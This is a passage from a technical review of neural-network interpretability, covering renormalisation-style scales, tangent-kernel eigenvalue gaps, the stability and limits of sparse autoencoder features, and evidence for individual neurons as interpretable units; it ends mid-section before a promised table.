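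They compared this fixed point with autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. The compressed patterns came closer to the fixed point as the researchers added layers, and as they extended the data from images of the digit 2 to all digits, letters and clothing. As the data broadened, the patterns at a given depth in deep belief networks, an older type of generative network, first approached the fixed point and then moved away from it. Because the units come in no particular order of coarseness, the researchers flipped and reordered them to get the best match before measuring the distance. The fixed point is the same whatever the data, so it describes how features are organised without identifying them.

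Width, the number of neurons in a layer, is a weaker candidate. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer is not a coarse description of one with 2,000, because no rule maps the states of one to those of the other. Greenspan and colleagues therefore treat width as a control parameter, like temperature. It helps determine which theory applies, since very wide networks approach a limit that physicists can solve, but it does not identify a level within a given network.

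The spectrum of the data comes closer to a physical scale. A kernel measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are patterns across the inputs, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of each one measures how readily the network learns it. Peraza Coppola and colleagues start from very wide networks. If $P$ is the number of training examples and $\kappa$ the amount of noise in training, the network learns a fraction

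$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P}$$

of pattern $k$. For many real datasets the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The amount of data then sets a cutoff $k_P \propto (P/\kappa)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, beyond which the network misses most of each pattern. With $\alpha = 1$, a hundred times more data might move the cutoff from the 100th pattern to the 1,000th.

Removing the unlearnable patterns and rescaling the rest is a real renormalisation procedure. For networks that depart only slightly from the solvable limit, Peraza Coppola and colleagues use it to classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant, and they derive a fixed point that governs learning from large datasets. But the cutoff is gradual. With $\alpha = 1$, the network learns 90 per cent of the pattern at $k_P/3$, half of the one at $k_P$, and 10 per cent of the one at $3k_P$. The eigenvalues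 follow a power law, which has no step because doubling $k$ always divides the eigenvalue by the same factor. The data share this lack of a natural scale with a magnet at its transition.

Another candidate uses the tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_\mu},$$

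where $f$ is the output and the $w_\mu$ are the weights. A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition, written with Claude, proposes turning this kernel into a random walk that mostly steps between strongly linked inputs. Groups that the walker rarely leaves become macrostates, as in Schulman and Gaveau's method. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the walk corresponds to a time scale of $-1/\ln\lambda$ steps. If the largest eigenvalues are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5, the last three correspond to about 100, 50 and 1.4 steps. The drop from 50 to 1.4 picks out three macrostates, without anyone choosing that number.

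The proposal is untested, and it leaves the choice of kernel and normalisation to the analyst. The walk is also artificial, since a network does not move from one input to another. The post acknowledges this and adds that the method still has no counterpart to a fixed point.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues think that a single natural scale, if one exists, would probably combine several of these candidates. The aims of their programme, published in February 2026, are to find the scales at which networks organise information, rank features by their relevance at a given scale, and limit the possible effects of whatever a coarse description leaves out. They call it implicit renormalisation when a network organises information in this way during training or use, and explicit renormalisation when an analyst does so afterwards with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.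 A good tool's resolution should be no finer than the structure the network has learned.

Greenspan and colleagues' clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. Noise destroys texture before overall shape, so increasing the noise removes features in order from fine to coarse. They cite experiments in which other researchers added noise to images and had a model remove it. At a critical noise level, the chance of recovering an image of the original class collapsed, as the researchers had predicted from artificial data with a known hierarchy. This is good evidence that image classes have a characteristic scale in such models. However, engineers built the sequence of noise levels into the method, and language models have no equivalent.

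The most ambitious part of the programme is a guarantee about separation of scales. In the notation used for coarse-graining, it would say that for a chosen behaviour $X$ and tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad\text{implies}\quad |X(x) - X(x')| \le \epsilon.$$

This is an approximate form of closure that must hold in the worst case as well as on average. Small fluctuations do not guarantee it. Suppose a network's output is $a + b + 100c$, where $c$ is usually about 0.001. Leaving out $c$ typically changes the output by 0.1, but it changes the output by 100 on an unusual input that raises $c$ to 1. A similar problem arises in physics with dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

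The guarantee is still a goal. The calculations closest to those in physics apply to very wide networks and other idealised cases. Greenspan and colleagues propose a toy model of renormalisation and a general tool for real networks, but leave developing both to future work. They also see no fundamental reason why networks must have the fixed points that make universality possible. Even if the programme succeeds, the analyst will still choose the behaviour and the tolerance.

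### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, use an information measure to choose the coarse variables. For each input they record only whether each neuron in a hidden layer is positive or negative, which gives a pattern $\phi$ of signs. A coarse description keeps some of the neurons and ignores the rest. To score it, the researchers take each group of patterns that now look alike and spread the group's total probability evenly over its members. If $p$ is the original distribution and $\bar p$ the reconstructed one, the mapping entropy is

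$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_\phi p(\phi)\,\ln\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}.$$

For a given number of neurons, the method keeps the subset with the lowest mapping entropy. It uses neither labels nor the network's output.

Suppose two neurons vary independently, and the first is positive for 80 per cent of inputs and the second for 50 per cent. The four possible patterns have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Keeping only the first neuron merges patterns that are equally common, so the distribution over patterns can be reconstructed perfectly and the mapping entropy is zero. Keeping only the second merges a pattern of probability 0.4 with one of 0.1 in each case, and the mapping entropy is 0.19 nats. The method therefore keeps the first neuron. Maximising mutual information would keep the second, because it gives 1 bit of information about which pattern occurred, compared with 0.72 bits for the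 first.

Mele and colleagues first tested the method on student networks with more hidden neurons than their teachers. When 10 student neurons were exact copies of two teacher neurons, the method kept one copy of each, without access to the teacher. It did the same when 25 student neurons copied five teacher neurons. Trained students match their teachers only approximately, and for these students the method had to keep four of the 10 neurons, or 15 of the 25, before it represented every teacher neuron equally.

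A second test used a network with 30 hidden neurons that had learned to tell smoothly varying signals from more jagged ones. Fifteen neurons (the local group) responded to a short stretch of the signal, and the other fifteen (the wave-like group) responded to a wave-like pattern across all of it. Either group could separate the two classes by itself. After 100 rounds of training, the method almost always chose local neurons. After 1,000 rounds, it still chose local neurons for very small subsets but chose almost only wave-like neurons for subsets of about ten or more. With 15 neurons kept, the mapping entropy of the local group rose from about 0.26 to 0.38 between rounds 100 and 1,000, while the wave-like group's stayed between 0.31 and 0.33.

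On the Ising chain, each description is a coarse-graining of the one before it. In this network, the best small subset and the best large subset contain different neurons, so the best descriptions do not form a hierarchy. An earlier study of Hopfield networks, *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features* (Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio, 2024), also found that the informative neurons depend on the level of detail, with three distinct regimes. The analyst chooses the subset size, and the method then finds the best subset of that size.

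The selected neurons carry information that matters for the task. Mele and colleagues deleted all the other neurons and found that the remaining network usually classified signals more accurately than networks with random subsets of the same size. The advantage was clearest when they kept 8 or 12 of the 30 neurons and had almost vanished at 22. A network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s gave similar results. But in the signal network, the researchers had to readjust the output threshold after each deletion, since accuracy would otherwise have been close to chance. They left for future work any comparison with pruning methods that use labels or gradients.

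The analyst also chooses the layer, the inputs and the measure, and reduces each activation to its sign. Because the search only selects a few whole neurons, it cannot find variables such as the overlaps that describe a Hopfield network, which are sums over all its neurons.

### Looking for a gap

An analyst can always impose a cutoff, for example by keeping the 100 largest eigenvalues of a kernel. A large drop after the 100th eigenvalue would be a reason to cut there, and the drop would exist whether or not anyone wanted a simpler description. Looking for such a gap in the measured eigenvalues is therefore one of the better tests of whether a scale is a property of the network.

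At least one trained network passes this test. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 29 and calculated the eigenvalues of its tangent kernel. The eigenvalues drop sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. If they followed a power law with $\alpha = 1$, the 57th would be 97 per cent of the 56th.

The number 56 also fits how the network adds $a$ and $b$. The network uses sine and cosine waves at 14 frequencies, which makes 28 waves in $a$ and 28 in $b$. It then forms 28 waves in $a + b$ and 28 in $a - b$. Lin found that the first block of 56 directions matches the waves in $a$ and $b$, and the second block matches the waves in the sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the waves in $a$ scored 27.5 with the first block and the waves in $a + b$ scored 26.5 with the second, compared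 with about 1.8 for random directions.

The second block's match with the sum waves developed during training and grew fastest around the onset of grokking, so it reflects something the network learned. The first block already overlapped with the waves in $a$ and $b$ before training because of how the kernel is built. A gap can therefore come from the architecture and the task as well as from learning. The gaps also separate whole blocks of 56 directions, so they don't determine how to divide each block into individual features.

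In a small transformer that learned the same kind of addition, the leading directions in several parts of the network matched waves at just two frequencies. Other training runs produce networks that use the same general algorithm but different frequencies. The frequencies are therefore facts about each trained network, but not universal in the physicist's sense.

Whether large language models have such a gap is an open question. Lin also examined Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, and found that the top directions of its tangent kernel match grammatical features better than the directions in which its activations vary most. This suggests that the kernel ranks directions in a useful order, but it could do so without a gap. Language is also far less regular than clock arithmetic, and its power laws make a clean gap less likely. To establish a gap in a language model, researchers would have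 to show that it stays in the same place when they change the text sample or the kernel, and that disturbing the directions below it barely changes the model's behaviour.

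## Whether learned features are units of the network or of the method

The eigenvalue gaps that Lin found in a small network separated whole blocks of directions but could not divide a block into individual features. To do that, interpretability researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. An SAE produces a long list of directions, many of which people can interpret at a glance. But the list depends on how the SAE is trained, so it is unclear whether it describes the network's own features or is partly a product of the SAE.

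### Superposition

A layer with $n$ neurons has $n$ dimensions, but it can represent more than $n$ features as long as few of them are present at once. Suppose two neurons carry three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A later neuron can read a feature by using the entries of its direction as weights. When only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. When all three are present, they cancel. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

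It also makes the features hard to recover. The activations (0.5, 0.87) might contain both A and B, or only a fourth feature, D, whose direction is the same as their sum. Choosing between these readings requires a further assumption, and SAEs are built on the assumption that few features are present at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

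$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active entries, so most of $z$ is zero, and the remaining entries are the sparse code for $x$. Each entry, together with the decoder direction it scales, is a latent. The set of directions is the dictionary. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

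The analyst chooses the dictionary size, the penalty $\lambda$ or the number $k$, the text that supplies the activations, and the layer. None of these choices comes from the network. The loss also has no term for how the network later uses $x$, so an SAE can achieve a low loss with directions that no later layer uses.

The penalty can even favour units that add no information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, represents a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each latent has activation 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, represents it with a single "blue square" latent whose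 activation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the network's activations perfectly. Training an SAE with nine latents therefore favours the combinations, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some directions in language models clearly correspond to features. A much stronger hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of a definite list of features, each with its own direction and a single meaning. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and people could search it for anything dangerous. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote researchers who hoped to use such a search to establish that a model will never lie.

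Critics of the strong hypothesis doubt that the world divides into simple concepts that a network could represent. "Dog" may be one concept or a compound of breeds, and adding latents to a sparse autoencoder does not settle which. With enough latents, the autoencoder could assign a separate one to every training example, and the code would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing.

Some variables in a network may have no meaning outside its computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, which would tell them little about a counter. Even knowing that a latent responds to Arabic does not tell them whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet or by its grammar.

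One objection from the philosophy of mind is that a complete list of explicit features could omit much of what a network can do. Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, where a system behaves as if it knew something that is not written down anywhere inside it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched two hundred moves ahead. It stores the result of the search but need not store the reason. Some knowledge has to be tacit, since a system that needed an explicit rule for applying every rule could never apply any of them.

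Even if these arguments are right, many features could have their own directions, and a particular network could still have a definitive list of features. But if that list exists and SAEs can find it, dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs should converge on the same latents. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members do not break down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them by a method they call stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks whether reconstruction improves. If it does, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information,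 and the researchers can replace its corresponding latents with the new one instead.

The researchers sorted latents quickly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smallest, and such latents tended to improve reconstruction. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. No size in the series looks like a natural stopping point either, since every doubling reduced the error by between 6 and 18 per cent.

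Other latents in larger dictionaries are finer versions of latents in smaller ones, which is called feature splitting. In an earlier study, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues also found latents in their larger SAE that each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they represented combinations like "blue square".

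To take such combinations apart, they trained a meta-SAE, whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and described each of 49,152 directions with about four of them on average. One of the original latents responds to Albert Einstein, and its direction breaks down roughly as

$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx c_1 d_{\text{scientists}} + c_2 d_{\text{famous people}} + c_3 d_{\text{Germany}} + c_4 d_{\text{astronomy}} + c_5 d_{\text{capital E}} + \dots,$$

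where the $c_i$ are positive weights. When the Einstein latent is active, the decoder adds $d_{\text{Einstein}}$ to the reconstruction. A smaller dictionary with no latent for Einstein could add nearly the same thing by activating the parts together. The meta-latents do resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which supports this reading.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55 per cent of the variation in the dictionary's directions, and some of the remainder may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The decomposition is therefore good evidence that "Einstein" is not an atom, but "scientists" may not be one either. Leask and colleagues also chose the size of the meta-SAE,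 and they do not claim that it found canonical units.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by an arbitrary value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

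Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. When they used nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared latents had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

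Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that much higher consistency is possible. They reported an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs trained on language models. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because an average includes partial matches that a threshold excludes. If half the latents match at 0.99 and half at 0.6, the average is about 0.80, but only half pass a threshold of 0.7.

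Song and colleagues also cite a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. It requires that no two codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activations. Combinations of features easily break this condition. In the nine-latent dictionary, "blue square" plus "red circle" gives the same activations as "blue circle" plus "red square". The theorem also assumes a large set of suitable examples. Its formula gives 940,800 for 16 latents with three active at a time, and vastly more for a realistic dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers poorly understand whether trained SAEs meet such conditions.

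A larger experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contained a close match and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. With the main TopK settings, 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words.

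The proportions also depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

More training reduced instability but did not eliminate it. After ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the TopK latents were still unstable.

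The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but the regions of activation space they span do, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. In such a case the data determine the plane but not the axes that an SAE draws in it. The result for GPT-2 is less clear-cut, because its unstable directions spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions.

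*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) describes a related cause of disagreement. Language models arrange some concepts along curves, such as a loop for the days of the week. One SAE might cover the loop with seven latents, another with twelve, and a third might use a few latents that span the plane containing it, yet all three could reconstruct the same loop. The paper reports that real SAEs often mix these strategies, so no single latent reveals the loop.

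Researchers can increase agreement between runs by constraining the SAE further. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) does this by putting the latents in a fixed order. However, agreement that results from a stricter constraint is weaker evidence about the network, because the constraint could make runs agree even if the features they learn are not units of the network.

The cutoff in TopK SAEs can also create changes that do not happen in the network. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one latent to zero and recorded which latents became active in an SAE at the next layer. In five public pairs of SAEs, the set of active latents changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, often because a latent had been just above or below the cutoff. Li then predicted how the intervention would affect Pythia-70M's choice between singular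 and plural verbs. Predictions that included latents switching on or off were less accurate than predictions that ignored them, because the switching implied a bigger change than the model made.

### Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

A latent that looks meaningful is good evidence about a network only if an SAE would not find equally meaningful latents in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it, and the researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell where the latent was active.

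In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where every token received fresh random numbers each time it appeared, scores were close to chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify. An SAE could then find real patterns that come from the text without finding anything the network learned.

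The trained models' latents were more sophisticated, however. Those in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while latents in random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Average interpretability scores do not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, this baseline nearly matched ordinary SAEs on three tests:

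| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third test tries, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

These results undermine the tests more than they undermine SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues emphasise. The restricted SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can move until its similarity to that feature is 0.6 without breaking the 0.8 limit. When the researchers froze the decoder completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained by one type of SAE fell from 85 to 58 per cent. Learning the directions therefore matters, but the standard scores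 capture only part of the difference.

The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. So an SAE may reconstruct the activations fairly well and still miss most of the features, even when a definitive list of them exists.

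### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, October 2026) begin with what people need from an explanation. They propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" and derive five requirements. Each latent should stand for one concept, no two should stand for the same concept, every relevant concept should have a latent, no latent should go unused, and only a few should be active on any input.

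This framework still depends on an observer, because the concepts are the ones people want to explain, and someone must state the level of detail in advance. If that level includes 10,000 concepts, a dictionary of 5,000 latents must omit or combine some of them, and one of 20,000 must duplicate some or leave latents unused. Once the level is fixed, how well a dictionary meets the framework's requirements is a matter of fact.

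Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. They asked a language model to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate a latent, given only a description of the latent. The model ranked the texts perfectly 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the codes, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The gap is small, though it appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs. Latents in the top quarter were also more likely to have near-duplicates.

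Units can be hard to count. Two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M are separate units if judged by when they fire, but close to one unit if judged by their effects on the model. One responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount.

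### Recurrence, steering and maps at two scales

Defenders of SAEs can point to good evidence that some latents keep reappearing. In Leask and colleagues' two smallest dictionaries, 879 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had a close match in the smaller. About half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment turned up in nearly every run. They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable share collapsed, although descriptions of the latents still scored well. The text and the method were the same, so the stability must depend partly on what GPT-2 learned. The evidence across different models is weaker. Researchers have matched some latents between language models with different architectures, but many others may have no match.

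Another defence is that researchers can steer a model by changing its latents. Steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units, since the restricted SAE worked as well as ordinary SAEs for editing facts. Bhalla and colleagues got smooth, predictable changes by moving activations along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. They argue that steering with a single latent is often unreliable because it pushes the activations off the curve. If so, the causal evidence is stronger for the curve than for the individual latents that cover it.

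A third defence accepts that dictionaries differ and compares them to maps. A map of a country and a map of one of its towns can both be correct, and neither has to show the true units of the landscape. Feature splitting sometimes fits this comparison well. The three base64 latents divide up the inputs that activated the original one, so the smaller dictionary is a coarse-graining of the larger for those inputs. The Einstein latent fits less well because it falls under scientists, famous people and Germany at once, and none of these categories contains the others.

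Larger dictionaries can also leave gaps in the broader concepts. An SAE's mathematics latent, for example, may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra latent activates instead. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent. They examined 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in an SAE with about a million latents, and 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts. On average, latents responded less reliably as dictionaries grew. The data therefore support the comparison with maps only in part, since a good map of a country still covers the towns that have their own maps. Some researchers have returned to neurons, which come with the network and require no choice of dictionary size.

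## Whether individual neurons are a privileged level

Anyone who opens a network's file finds the same neurons, while two people who train sparse autoencoders on that network may get different latents. This alone does not make neurons special, because the same is true of the residual stream's entries, and researchers seldom expect the stream's 17th entry to mean anything by itself. Researchers treat neurons differently for a mathematical reason that does not depend on the analyst.

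### Rotating a layer

Suppose one layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix of weights $W_{\text{out}}$, and a later layer reads from it through $W_{\text{in}}$. Pick any rotation $R$, and let $R^\top$ be the reverse rotation. Replacing $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ changes nothing downstream, because

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(RW_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}.$$

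Applying matching rotations to all the weights that read from or write to the stream can change every entry in it without changing the network's outputs. This works even in models such as Llama that rescale the stream, because the rescaling depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and on fixed factors that the next weights can absorb. So nothing in the network makes one set of axes for the stream better than another.

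An MLP removes this freedom by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Take two neurons whose incoming sums are 1 and −1, and an output that adds their activations. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), so the output is 1. Now rotate the sums by 45 degrees before ReLU and rotate them back afterwards:

$$(1, -1)\ \xrightarrow{\text{rotate}}\ (1.41,\ 0)\ \xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\ (1.41,\ 0)\ \xrightarrow{\text{rotate back}}\ (1, -1).$$

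The output is now 0, and no change to the later weights can correct this for every input. Later weights can compensate for an invertible linear change before ReLU only if the change reorders the neurons, multiplies each one by a positive number, or does both. These changes don't mix neurons.

Coordinates that the architecture singles out like this form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a basis with which the architecture encourages features to align. This encouragement does not guarantee alignment. A network with random weights has the same privileged basis, though its neurons have learned nothing. A trained network could also represent two features by the directions (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), and then both neurons would respond to both features.

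Neuroscience offers some reason to expect individual neurons to align with meaningful variables. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that simple biological constraints, such as nonnegative firing rates and limited energy, each break a symmetry in network models. Models with these constraints predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons. Language models learn under different constraints, so researchers have to check whether neurons in those models also align with meaningful variables.

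### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of the privileged basis almost directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred a plural verb to a singular one. They ranked the model's parts by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top few, and fixed all the others at their average values. The kept parts form a good circuit if keeping only them preserves the preference and removing only them eliminates it.

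The researchers described the same MLPs in two ways, by their neuron activations and by the vector each MLP adds to the residual stream. The nonlinearity acts on the neurons, while the output vector has no privileged basis. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the output vectors, and about 200 neurons were enough to meet both requirements almost perfectly.

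Earlier work had compared sparse autoencoders with the output an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than with the layer's neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are. Switching to neurons narrowed the gap, but autoencoder latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits under a common method of estimating influence. Neurons gave circuits of similar size only when Arora and colleagues used a better estimate, so the comparison depends partly on how influence is estimated. A small circuit also doesn't require each neuron to have one meaning, since a neuron can help to choose a plural verb and do something unrelated elsewhere.

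### Audits of single neurons

The case for neurons as units of meaning became prominent in October 2026, when Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it he withdrew a well-known claim from *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, that InceptionV1 puts a car feature in superposition by spreading it over dog neurons in the next layer. He now says that this was not superposition, because nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination.

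Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one car neuron in a small network corresponded to several neurons for particular kinds of car in a large one.

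This resembles feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, except that the analyst picks the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, while the neurons' level of detail is a fact about the finished network, even though engineers chose its width. That level of detail is specific to the network, since "car" may be one unit in a small network and a family of units in a larger one trained on the same pictures.

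Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. In this model and in Llama, a neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth relative of ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Counting poles separately raises the share with one main job, because a neuron that responds to French on one side and to cooking on the other counts as two poles with one job each.

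Some headlines compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures do not measure the same thing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL's weights did not change in those three years, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

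### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues made more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

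They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model that saw only the description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as broad as "places in the American West" would probably do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones a model had guessed from the description, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron. In the third test, a model that received the description wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is difficult with a wrong description.

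A reply soon qualified the figure of 92.2 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete in a single ranking. The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, which have no experts:

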